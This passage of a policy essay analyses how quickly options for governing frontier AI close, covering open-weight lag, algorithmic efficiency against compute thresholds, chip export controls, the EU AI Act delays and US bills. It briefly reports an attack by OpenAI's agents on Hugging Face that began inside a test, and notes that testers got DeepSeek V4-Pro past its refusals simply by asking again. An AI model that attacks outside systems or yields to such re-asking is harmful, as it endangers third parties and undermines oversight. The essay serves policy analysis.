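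Only the developers have the old safety methods, the new models and the computing power to combine them. They could publish the comparison voluntarily, or a law could require it at every major release, with an outside evaluator keeping some of the tests secret. Sonnet 5's 60-hour experiment suggests that a small version might be affordable. After several releases, a government could see a rough trend. If safety research stayed well ahead, waiting would at least lead to safer models. If it only kept up or fell behind, deferral would save compliance costs without improving safety.

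## How fast the options for control close

Better research is of little use to a government that can no longer act on it. The worked example gave the government a single window, with an average length of 24 months. A real government has several options, and each closes for its own reason:

- It can keep a dangerous capability out of published weights. A single developer can end this option by uploading a file.
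- It can regulate the few companies with enough compute to build the most capable models. This option lasts until other developers can build equally dangerous models with much less.
- It can hold a lead over a rival country, so that its own companies have time to be careful.
- It can change how companies build and use AI before whole industries depend on doing it differently.

Barnett judges that it would be almost impossible to reverse the release of a catastrophically dangerous model or the discovery of more efficient algorithms. He thinks the spread of chips and society's dependence on AI would be difficult to reverse, but that governments could still undo the political influence of AI companies. If he is right, mistakenly delaying standards would do the most harm where those standards cover model weights and algorithms.

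### Who reaches a capability, and when

Two effects that Pilz and colleagues described in 2023 help explain why the options for control close at different speeds. As chips and algorithms improve, ever smaller developers can reach a given capability (the access effect), while the biggest spenders stay ahead (the performance effect).

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) placed 179 models on a single scale by combining their scores on 38 benchmarks. The best models improved by about 0.55 units a year, which is roughly the difference between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. A developer whose training compute never grew would still gain about 0.3 units a year from better algorithms. It would need about 22 months to make the progress that the leaders make in 12, so the gap between them would grow.

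According to Bengio and colleagues, the compute used to train the most compute-intensive models has grown about fivefold a year, and the largest training runs have now probably exceeded 10²⁶ operations.

Developers who are behind can catch up on a task if performance on it has a ceiling. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a richer developer gains almost nothing by spending more on that task. Some dangerous capabilities may also need little compute. AlphaFold, a program that predicts protein structures, took about a thousandth of the compute that OpenAI used for GPT-3, and Pilz and colleagues warn that similar tools could help people develop biological weapons. A rule that covers only the largest training runs would miss such tools from the start.

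### How long a capability stays out of published weights

Someone who can download a model doesn't need to train one. Barnett notes that a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run, and that the weights of the top open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive.

The time available therefore depends on how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones. For each day from January to late May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available and measured how far back it had to go to find a leading model that was not significantly better. The lag averaged four months. The average rises to six months if the open-weight model must have a higher estimated score, rather than one close enough that the difference could be chance. Epoch had earlier found an average lag of three months for January 2023 to October 2025.

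General scores may hide differences in the abilities that worry governments most. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests hacking separately, and its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, put leading open-weight models four to seven months behind closed ones. The best open-weight model it tested, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well on short tasks as a closed model released four months earlier. On simulated attacks against whole networks, it matched one released almost seven months earlier. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for models released from January to September 2025. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities, so these figures can't be used to estimate the lag in abilities related to biological weapons.

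The real gap may be larger. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them more aggressively for public ones, and leading companies sometimes don't release their best models. *How far behind are open models?*, a LessWrong post, compares results on public and private tests and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. By that estimate, a four-month gap would actually be nearly eight months.

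A sudden advance by the leaders could also lengthen the lag of open-weight models. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had observed. AISI's July result does not predict how soon open-weight models will match them. At the measured lag, open-weight models would match them between August and November.

The later evidence is mixed. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, beat GLM-5.2 at hacking but remained far behind the leading American models. In October, GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's hacking index, and Epoch's *Open-weight models* put it six to seven months behind.

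A government that starts work when a closed model first shows a dangerous ability may have only months before the same ability appears in an open-weight model. AISI found that the safeguards in recent open-weight models hardly impeded its tests. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a task, the testers could usually get it to comply just by asking again.

Western governments cannot stop the Chinese developers Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek from publishing weights, but domestic rules can still keep American and European developers from publishing models more dangerous than those already available. The White House has not tried this. Its voluntary framework for reviewing models reportedly leaves out open-weight ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

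Barnett thinks governments could lose control even earlier, when a developer finishes training a dangerous model. Training leaves copies of the weights on many machines, and nobody knows how to prove to a rival country that every copy is gone.

### How long a rule on large training runs lasts

If nobody publishes the weights, other developers have to train their own model, and the speed of algorithmic progress determines how soon they can afford to. Researchers disagree widely about that speed.

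A 2024 paper by Ho and others, which used 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, found that the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months (95% range 4.5 to 14.3 months), according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). At that rate, the compute needed falls about threefold a year.

Ho and colleagues later found a faster rate. They described a model's capability *C* in terms of its training compute *F*:

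*C* = *k* ln *F* + *b*

Here *k* is how much capability extra compute buys, and *b* is the quality of the algorithms. If *b* rises by Δ*b* in a year, developers can reach the same capability with e^(Δ*b*/*k*) times less compute. Three families of Meta's Llama models gave an average *k* of 0.168, and *b* rose by 0.297 a year among leading models, so the required compute fell by

e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6 times a year

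Small changes in *k* change the estimate a lot because *k* is in the exponent. The Llama 2 family alone gives a factor of about 4 per year, and the Llama 3.1 family alone gives about 20. Across all three families, the possible range is from no progress to a factor of 50 per year.

The highest estimates come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Barnett works. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) covers only models that reached a given capability with less compute than any earlier model. The required compute fell by a factor of 16 or 60 a year, depending on the averaging method. The author expects it to fall by a factor of about 20 over the next year, with an 80% range from 2 to 200.

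MIRI asks the right question for a compute threshold, because the rule fails as soon as one developer finds a method that needs little enough compute to stay under the threshold. But MIRI's estimate relies on very few models at each level of capability. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho points out that fitting lines to so few points has occasionally produced rates as absurd as 30,000 times a year. He also criticizes his own 2024 paper for assuming that all companies had equally good algorithms and data. A critic argued that correcting this could make the estimated rate of progress as much as nine times slower. Ho's best guess is 10 times a year, with an 80% range from 2 to 50.

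Suppose a dangerous capability first needs 10²⁶ operations, and a rule covers every training run above 10²⁵, the figure in Anthropic's proposal. If the required compute falls *r* times a year, the capability slips below the line after

12 × ln(10²⁶/10²⁵) / ln *r* months

| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Months until the capability slips below the line |
|---|---|
| 3 times | 25 |
| 6 times | 15 |
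| 16 times | 10 |
| 60 times | 7 |

Ho's best guess gives 12 months, and his 80% range gives 7 to 40 months. So the same rule might last over three years or no longer than a single legislative session.

Epoch AI's compute estimates for individual models allow a rough check of the formula. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 after training it with about 3.3 × 10²⁵ operations. Three months later, an update of DeepSeek-R1 matched its general score with about 4 × 10²⁴. The formula predicts that the compute needed for this level of capability would fall below 10²⁵ operations after 13 months if it shrank 3-fold a year, and after three and a half months even if it shrank 60-fold a year.

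Two models are too few to establish a rate, and DeepSeek may have done better on public benchmarks than in real use. But the example shows a weakness in the calculation. The first developer to reach a capability has rarely found the method that needs the least compute. If the first model uses 10²⁶ operations but a more efficient developer could already have reached the same capability with a third as many, the 25 months in the table shrink to 13.

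The calculation also leaves out several ways to avoid a large training run:

- **Fine-tuning.** A developer can give a published model new abilities with a little extra training, which is a small run unless the rule also counts the original one.
- **Distillation.** This can save most of the compute. Ho's example is DistilBERT, an early language model that kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the compute.
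- **Stolen weights.** A thief doesn't need to train anything.
- **Running costs.** A model that is cheap to train may be expensive to use, which would delay its spread.

The high cost of running capable models offers less protection every year. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, the price of using a model with a given capability has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the benchmark. Better algorithms account for only about a threefold annual fall in the price of open-weight models. The rest comes from better chips, pricing decisions and developers spending more on training to make the finished model cheaper to run. Cutting running costs tenfold this way takes 10 to 100 times more training compute.

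If a developer can also make up for less training compute by spending more to run the model, it could get under the threshold immediately by cutting training compute tenfold and accepting running costs three to ten times higher. A criminal group with one target might gladly pay those costs.

A government could keep lowering the compute threshold if its law allows such quick updates, but the rule would then cover more and more developers. If the training compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold each year, a threshold that starts at 10²⁶ operations would have to drop to 4.6 × 10²³ after three years to keep covering that capability. That is less than Meta used to train Llama 2-70B, which it released in 2023.

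### Chips and the lead over a rival

Governments can still find most of the world's AI computing power. Barnett writes that the vast majority of AI chips, measured by performance, are in relatively few large data centres, mostly in the United States. A small number of factories make virtually all advanced AI chips. He thinks this concentration would make limits on training much easier to enforce.

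Chips already get past the export controls that Amodei wants to tighten. Barnett reports that chips are spreading through smuggling and legal sales, and the number in smaller countries is growing rapidly. Smuggled chips may leave no sales or financial records, so officials cannot easily tell how many they have missed.

A fixed number of missing chips becomes more dangerous as algorithms improve. Suppose training a model takes 20,000 chips today. In two years, it would take about 2,200 if the required compute falls by a factor of 3 each year, or about 560 if it falls by a factor of 6. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concludes that inspectors would have to monitor a growing amount of computing power, or monitor a large amount from the start. Chips also provide about 1.3 times as much computing power per dollar each year. Combined with the same algorithmic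 progress, that would reduce the cost of a $100 million training run to between $1.6 million and $6.6 million in two years.

Controls on chipmaking equipment can probably wait longer than controls on the chips themselves, because new manufacturing methods have historically taken decades to mature. Barnett also wants chips to report their own location. Each month of delay makes this requirement less useful, because chips sold before it takes effect would lack the mechanism, which would be hard to add later.

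It is harder to estimate how long the American lead will last. Most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese, so the lag of open-weight models behind closed ones is also a rough measure of that lead, with the same weaknesses. CAISI judged GLM-5.2, probably the best open-weight model at the time, significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. An American company that is still eight months ahead in general ability after a delay might have a much larger or much smaller lead in the specific field a safety rule covers.

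Export controls also don't prevent distillation, which needs access to a rival's model but far fewer chips. The Decoder suggests that distillation may help explain why Kimi K3 was so far behind at hacking. This would make sense if American companies' models refuse the most dangerous requests, because a developer copying their answers would then have little to copy. Safeguards against misuse might then also protect the American companies' lead.

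### Practices that become hard to change

Businesses and public services can come to depend on AI without anyone deciding they should. Barnett expects restrictions to become more costly as AI spreads through the economy, the armed forces and daily life, and he notes that investors in data centres are already counting on further progress. Voters may also resist losing a tool they like, although job losses or attacks could turn them against it.

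If a hospital uses today's AI models to write letters, a rule about training future models has little effect on it. Barnett therefore wants any limits on development to leave existing systems running. A rule that took those systems away would be much harder to adopt once people depended on them.

Pilz and colleagues describe a related problem, in which a leading company builds its model into products that customers already use. Switching suppliers then becomes expensive, even if a competitor's model is equally good or safer. Open-weight models create a different kind of lock-in, because no provider can change or withdraw them. AISI lists this as a benefit, but it also means that a business can keep using an unsafe version for as long as it likes.

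Developers' technical choices can also become hard to reverse. If several companies build their systems around models whose reasoning nobody can read, as some experts feared after OpenAI released Astra, a later rule requiring readable reasoning might force them to rebuild much of their work. The same rule would require far less rebuilding if it took effect while only one company had made that choice.

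### The case that a later rule would still be in time

People who would rather wait can accept all of these trends. They can argue that old capabilities spread, but the newest and most dangerous ones still appear first in a few large companies, so a government that missed the chance to regulate older models can still regulate new ones.

The performance effect supports compute thresholds. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, the capability in the calculation drops below the threshold after 15 months. If the largest training runs keep growing fivefold a year, they will be about eight times larger by then, and a rule that covers them will still cover the leading companies. These companies have also become more secretive about their methods, so some improvements reach competitors late.

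Small developers may benefit less from new algorithms than the estimates imply. Ho's essay for Epoch AI describes experiments comparing the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design. The Transformer cut the compute needed by a factor of 6 at a very small scale and by a factor of 26 at a scale 30 times larger. If many advances work like this, measured progress partly reflects the leaders' growing budgets, and a developer with little compute will take longer to catch up.

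They also argue that society can use the interval to defend itself. AISI calls the lag between closed and open-weight models "a preparation time" for people who protect computer systems. Open-weight models can also help these defenders. According to The Next Web, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents attacked it.

Where software cannot defend against an attack, a government may be able to control something else the attacker needs. Pilz and colleagues suggest screening orders for synthetic DNA and restricting laboratory equipment. These measures would still work after a dangerous model had spread.

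This is a good answer to anyone who claims that a government must act this year or never. It is less convincing about the harm done by waiting. If open-weight models stay six months behind closed ones, a rule on publication that takes effect in January 2027 comes too late for abilities that closed models had by July 2026. A rule that takes effect a year later comes too late for those they had by July 2027. Each month of delay adds another month of progress that can't be recalled. That may not matter for years, but it would matter very much in the month when a model first became able to help someone start a pandemic.

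The interval is also less useful in biology, where a defender with a much better model may still be unable to produce a vaccine in time. Even in computer security, it may be too short for many organisations. Papadatos, a critic of open release quoted by The Next Web, says that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week but a hospital cannot. Security fixes can also help attackers. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 could use public Firefox security fixes that had not yet reached users to build working attacks for about $1,000 each. So the people who most need the preparation time are those who install updates slowly, and a stronger model at a large company doesn't by itself speed them up.

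Attackers also pay less to use open-weight models. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI estimated that the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task and the closed Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. A group with a fixed budget could make about 45 attempts with DeepSeek for every one with Claude.

### How to measure the windows

The most useful measurement for published weights would be the date when an open-weight model matches Mythos Preview on private hacking tests. It would show whether open-weight models still lag by four to seven months after a sudden advance. Governments would need to measure biology separately, where nobody has published a comparable lag.

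A yearly experiment could narrow the range of 3 to 60 times a year. A government laboratory could ask a skilled team to reproduce an older model's abilities with as little compute as possible, once from scratch and once with distillation. This would directly measure how long a threshold lasts and how much of the saving depends on access to stronger models. Developers could help by disclosing how much compute they use after initial training, since Ho says there is too little public data to work out a trend.

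To estimate their country's lead over a rival, officials need to compare unreleased models as well as public ones. They can require domestic companies to report what their unreleased models can do, but for foreign models they would have to rely on intelligence gathering or an agreement to exchange information.

Dependence is the hardest to measure, because the number of companies using AI is a poor measure of how well they could manage without it. Regulators could ask banks, hospitals and power companies to switch off a particular AI system for a day and record what stops working. If almost nothing stops one year and most operations stop the next, a rule that would withdraw the system is already much harder to adopt.

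## How long a binding rule takes to make and to correct

A government that finds a dangerous ability in a closed model may have only four to seven months before an open-weight model has the same ability. Passing a binding rule usually takes much longer. The rule may also turn out to be wrong, so the time needed to correct it matters too.

### Six and a half years to a European rule

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024, 39 months later. Most duties for high-risk systems were to start later. Suppliers of stand-alone systems, such as software that screens job applicants, had until August 2026. Suppliers of AI built into products such as medical devices and lifts had until August 2027, according to National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*.

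The July 2026 postponement moved these dates by 16 and 12 months, to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. If the new dates hold, the duties will first apply 79 and 87 months after the Commission proposed them.

The delay came mostly from harmonised standards, the technical documents that spell out how to meet the Act's aims, such as accuracy and human oversight. A company that follows one gets a "presumption of conformity", meaning authorities assume it complies unless someone shows otherwise. Without a standard, a company still has to comply but must work out for itself how to prove it.

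The Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for these documents in May 2023, and their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, is writing them. According to *AI Act*, a timeline by the European Parliament's research service, the committee missed its first deadline of April 2025 and an extended one of August 2025. The first standard, on quality management in companies that supply AI systems, appeared in October 2026, 18 months after the original deadline. The others are still unfinished.

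Missing science explains only part of this. The Commission made its request 14 months before the EU published the final text of the Act, so the committee began work on requirements that legislators were still changing. The committee also works by consensus among national standards bodies, which comment and vote on each draft. And people who usually write standards for things like electrical safety had to cover risks to basic rights, for which there were few accepted tests. More research would have helped only with the last of these difficulties.

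### The reason for the postponement, and the replies

The European Parliament and Council wrote in the amending law that these delays, and similar ones in setting up national authorities, had made compliance more burdensome than expected. Pala (2026) reported for the Anadolu news agency that industry and member states had also worried that neither companies nor regulators would be ready.

Digital-rights groups objected to the change because people would have to wait for protections that legislators had already promised them. Vera Lúcia Raposo, a law professor who considers the Act too demanding, complained that the change left it just as demanding. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026), she calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and writes that Brussels had only given itself more time.

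An exemption for existing systems strengthens the rights groups' objection to the 16-month delay. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), if a company has lawfully sold at least one unit of a high-risk system before the duties apply, it can keep selling that type and model afterwards without meeting them, as long as the design stays the same. Except for systems meant for public authorities, any high-risk system that reaches the market during the extra 16 months can therefore escape the duties indefinitely if nobody changes it significantly.

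The Commission's reason is also weaker than it looks, because a duty can apply on time without finished standards. Duties for general-purpose AI models, the kind behind ChatGPT, have applied since August 2025, although the Commission had not requested harmonised standards for them by October 2026. Their developers can use a code of practice instead, though it does not carry the presumption of conformity. This is easier to arrange for a few large model developers than for the many companies, some of them small, that sell high-risk systems. The Commission also could not fine the model developers until August 2026.

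The Commission originally wanted the high-risk duties to start 6 or 12 months after it confirmed that standards and other compliance tools were available. Cuatrecasas reports that the Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, rejected this trigger in favour of fixed dates. A fixed date lets companies plan and puts pressure on the committee, but if the standards are late again, legislators will face the same choice in 2027. As of November 2026 the dates had not changed, and Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) advised companies not to count on another extension.

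Postponing the duties took eight months, compared with 39 for the Act itself. The Commission proposed the postponement in November 2025, and it took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the old deadline.

### What the EU did not postpone

Legal 500 lists several parts of the Act that already apply:

- Bans on practices such as social scoring and manipulative AI have applied since February 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover.
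- Developers of general-purpose models have had to keep technical documentation and publish a summary of their training data since August 2025.
- Since August 2026, companies have had to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system and to label deepfakes. Systems already on the market got four more months to mark their output in a form that software can read.

The law that postponed the high-risk duties also created a ban on AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent or sexual abuse material involving children. The Commission had not proposed this ban. The Council added it to its negotiating position in March 2026, and the Parliament wanted a similar one. The ban was due to apply from 2 December, about nine months after the Council added it.

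Legislators could write this rule quickly because they could add it to a law they were already amending, nobody doubted the harm, and developers already had ways to reduce it. They also didn't have to wait for a technical standard, because the rule requires "reasonable and adequate" safeguards from any developer whose system could foreseeably produce such images. Under the law's explanatory text, safeguards count as adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the images or make them sufficiently unlikely in that system.

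A rule of this kind keeps up with research without being amended, because the required safeguards improve as the best available ones do. But a developer cannot be sure in advance what a regulator will accept. It is also less suitable where nobody has an adequate safeguard yet, as may be true for loss of control.

### Two years in the American states

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in California in February 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. Newsom objected that the bill picked out models by their size and cost, whether or not people used them for anything risky. He then asked a group of experts for advice, which led to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, drew on that report and took effect on 1 January 2026, about 23 months after he had introduced SB 1047.

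The 23 months ended in a milder law than SB 1047. SB 53 makes large developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but it does not require the outside audits that SB 1047 would have made compulsory from January 2026. Illinois has since passed SB 315, which does require outside audits, starting in 2028. The first audits under a state law will therefore come about two years later than under SB 1047, and almost four years after Wiener proposed them.

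The main gain from the time between SB 1047 and SB 53 was broader agreement on light duties. Ball, who had opposed SB 1047, supported SB 53, as did Anthropic. Nobody used that time to produce a tested threshold for blocking a dangerous model.

New York was about as fast as California. Legislators introduced the RAISE Act, which also requires safety plans and incident reports from large developers, in March 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, and it applies from January 2027, which is 22 months after its introduction.

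Congress has spent much of this period debating whether states should be allowed to pass such laws. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and in March 2026 the White House asked for a "minimally burdensome national standard" (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). Neither step repealed any state law, because neither was a statute.

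The trade group's chief economist counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. Many of them concern narrow subjects, so the totals are a poor guide to frontier safety, but they may explain why companies would like a single national rule. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Matt Schruers, who heads the group, warned that states could define AI products differently. On the same panel, Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, attacked a proposal to override state laws for three years, saying, "Three years is a lifetime in AI."

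### What became binding after July 2026

Ball had expected governments to act within weeks once they saw real danger. The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in July 2026 was a fair test of that expectation because it was public, alarming and easy to understand. These were the main federal responses by the start of December.

| Response | Date | Position at the start of December | New duties for developers? |
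|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Introduced 23 July | In a House committee | Not unless it passes |
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced 23 July | One sponsor is rewriting it | Not unless it passes |
| AI Emergency Button Act | Blocked 16 September | Not passed | Not unless it passes |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Signed 29 September | Six companies have signed | Voluntary only |
| Super Intelligence Force | Announced 4 October | Due to report within 120 days | None |

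Four and a half months after the July attack, the federal government had not passed a binding safety rule in response. The closest any state had come was a group of new California laws that set up a process for validating AI auditors. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) mentions these laws but does not connect them to the attack.

The Accord came ten weeks after OpenAI disclosed the attack. The companies agreed to monitor their models during training and use, have an internal team check the controls, hire an outside auditor, and put a board committee in charge. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the Accord names no common auditor and no single testing method. It also sets no pass mark, and the only remedy is each company's own promise to fix what its auditor finds. The Accord says only that turning these steps into law may make sense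 "over time".

According to Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026), the Accord could still matter in court because voluntary commitments can shape what counts as reasonable conduct, even for companies that did not sign. Crowell & Moring warns that the companies' agreement to meet regularly to set standards may raise antitrust concerns. Plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to slow development.

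On the same day, Trump signed an executive order that binds only federal agencies. It requires them to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

### Why Congress did not act faster

Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, asked the Senate in September to fast-track his AI Emergency Button Act, which would require advanced AI models to have a kill switch. Fast-tracking needs every senator's consent, and Rand Paul, another Republican, objected. According to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), Paul wanted Congress to understand the technology better first, and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software for analysing prescriptions. He offered a committee to study the risks, but Kennedy refused because another study could cause further delay.

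As Paul pointed out, a broadly worded mandate could cover harmless software. Legislators can fix that without new research by defining the systems more narrowly.

The congressional calendar also left little time for legislation. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reported that the House had one week left in September before it recessed until after the November elections, and that Speaker Mike Johnson said AI legislation could not be rushed.

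The AI Kill Switch Act shows the mistakes lawmakers can make when they respond quickly. According to Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), the bill would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the ability to "throttle, suspend, or shut them down". The Department of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown after a serious incident and fine a company $20 million a day for defying an emergency order.

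Lieu and his co-sponsor introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack, but the bill might not have covered that attack. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), it covers only incidents outside structured testing, and only systems that a company offers to others. The attack began inside a test, with a model OpenAI had not released. The bill also applies only to systems that cost over $100 million in computing to train. SB 1047 used the same figure in 2024, and DeepSeek's cheap model made it look outdated within months.

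The committee that has had the bill since July could correct these faults in an afternoon by changing two definitions, though people who would rather wait can cite the faults as proof that hurried laws are badly targeted. Drafting the bill took days, and most of the time since then has been spent waiting for Congress to take it up.

Lieu wants Congress to pass the bill before its term ends on 3 January 2027, when the bill would otherwise lapse and have to be introduced again. The department would have 90 days after passage to write the rules, so they could be due as late as early April, nearly nine months after the attack.

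The new Congress may be keener to regulate AI. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than half of voters in an exit poll said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice, and that Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. But most bills need 60 Senate votes to end debate, and overriding a presidential veto takes two thirds of each chamber, which is 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member votes. With 56 seats, Democrats would need at least four Republican senators to pass most bills and eleven to override a veto.

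The FRONTIER Act may lose its Republican support. Its Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, is rewriting it so that stricter state laws stay in force, and wants to add audits of AI systems that help build their successors. Her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, has not agreed to the changes. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) predicts that divided government will make the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

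Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that the Trump administration's task force will consider whether AI companies should have to tell the government about security breaches and hacking incidents. California has required developers to report serious safety incidents since January.

So the government did respond, as Ball predicted, but he was wrong if he expected a law within weeks. His pandemic example helps explain why officials can act faster than legislatures, because in 2020 they used emergency powers that legislatures had given them long before. The White House also moved quickly against Fable in June 2026, but it had no settled criteria. To respond quickly and by known rules, a government needs a law that already gives it the power. The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend a model's development or use in the face of "imminent catastrophic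 risk".

### An early rule that scientists relaxed

The best-known example of a strict early rule that people later corrected comes from genetics. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genes from different organisms. They feared that altered bacteria might spread cancer genes or antibiotic resistance. Researchers largely respected the pause.

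In February 1975, scientists meeting at Asilomar, California, agreed to resume most of the work under safety precautions matched to the estimated risk. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of the country's medical research, issued strict guidelines based on this approach in June 1976, 23 months after the letter. California took about as long with SB 53.

The NIH guidelines banned some experiments and required special laboratories or weakened bacteria for others. Researchers then learned that the usual laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to survive and spread outside the laboratory, and tests of the feared hazards were reassuring. NIH substantially relaxed the guidelines in January 1979, two and a half years after issuing them, and relaxed them further over the next few years.

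NIH could do this because the guidelines were conditions of its funding. An advisory committee could propose changes and the director could approve them without a vote in Congress. Legislators considered writing the restrictions into a statute in the late 1970s, but no bill passed. The rules also let most research continue under precautions, so scientists kept gathering evidence about the hazard while the rules applied, and in Fisher and Hanemann's terms, this learning depended partly on acting.

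The comparison between AI developers and the geneticists of 1976 is limited. The guidelines bound researchers who depended on public grants, while private companies followed them only voluntarily. Frontier AI companies don't need grants and have far more money at stake. The guidelines were also easier to correct because the scientists themselves wanted looser rules. An AI regulator that found its first standard too weak would have to tighten it against the wishes of the companies it regulates.

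### An early rule that stayed

By contrast, the EU approved no new genetically modified crops from late 1998 to 2004, because several governments refused to allow any until it had stricter rules. Even after those rules came into force, governments rarely agreed on approvals. An insect-resistant maize that the EU had approved in 1998 remained almost the only modified crop on European farms for decades. In 2015 the EU also gave each country the right to ban cultivation on its own territory, and many did.

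The rules changed little in response to new evidence. In 2010 the Commission summarised more than 130 research projects and concluded that genetically modified organisms were not in themselves riskier than conventionally bred plants. It did not propose much lighter rules for many gene-edited plants until 2023.

Whether this counts as a failure to correct a mistake depends on what people wanted from the restrictions. Many Europeans objected to corporate control of seeds or wanted to choose what they ate, and safety research could not resolve either concern. But someone who supported the restrictions in 1998 only until the science was clearer would have waited a very long time for them to be removed.

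The two cases suggest that an early rule is easier to correct when a single body can change it and people press for the change. One American agency could change the DNA guidelines, and scientists pressed hard for looser ones. Changing the European rules took the agreement of many governments. European shoppers also gained little from modified crops and had no reason to demand them.

### Early AI rules have been easy to loosen

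The evidence so far suggests that early AI rules are not hard to undo, although Ball and Winter and Bullock worry that they will be. The EU took eight months to postpone its duties for high-risk AI systems. Colorado passed a broad AI law in May 2024 and replaced it two years later, before its main duties had applied. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the replacement relies on giving people notice and that EPIC, a privacy group, thinks it removes "many important safety and testing requirements".

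Both changes came before the duties applied. A rule is probably easiest to repeal at that stage, because no auditors earn their living from it and no agency has staff to defend it. The European crop rules became entrenched after years of operation.

Neither change came from research showing that the danger was smaller than people had thought. The EU acted because preparations were late, and Colorado acted while facing lawsuits from Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department. These cases show that legislators can loosen an AI rule quickly, but not that they will loosen the right ones. In the worked example, a repealable standard is valuable because the government drops it only after good news. A government that drops it because of lobbying gets the savings without knowing whether the systems are safe.

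### Keeping thresholds up to date

Compute thresholds need correcting more often than other parts of a rule. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to pose "systemic risk", and its provider has additional duties. In May 2025, the updated DeepSeek-R1, which was below that threshold, matched Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was above it. Better training methods had therefore undermined the threshold about two months before the duties it triggers began to apply.

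How much this matters depends on who can change the threshold. The Commission can revise the EU's threshold without a new law, unless the Parliament or the Council objects within a few months. It can also designate a dangerous model that falls below the threshold. In California, a state department must recommend updates to SB 53's definitions every year from 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them.

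If the compute needed for a given capability falls *r* times a year and a revision takes *L* months, the threshold will be too high by the time the revision takes effect, by a factor of

*r*^(*L*/12)

With Ho's best guess of *r* = 10, a threshold that takes six months to revise is about 3 times too high. One that takes 23 months, as California's law did, is about 80 times too high. With a slower rate of *r* = 3, the factors are 1.7 and 8. Letting an agency revise the threshold therefore helps more than choosing the right number at the start.

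### Review clauses and sunset clauses

A review clause requires someone to re-examine a rule at set times. The EU's Act has one for its list of banned practices, and the 2026 law refers to that clause when it adds the ban on sexual images. A review is useful only if somebody acts on the result, and California's annual recommendations could go unread.

A sunset clause is stronger because the rule expires on a set date unless legislators renew it. This should appeal to people who fear entrenchment, since keeping the rule takes a new vote. But experience with sunsets in other fields is mixed, and in two US cases the expiry date did not force Congress to follow the evidence. Congress set several surveillance powers in the 2001 Patriot Act to expire in 2005, then kept extending them until some lapsed in 2020. Its 1994 ban on certain semi-automatic weapons expired on schedule in 2004, when supporters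 could not get the votes to renew it.

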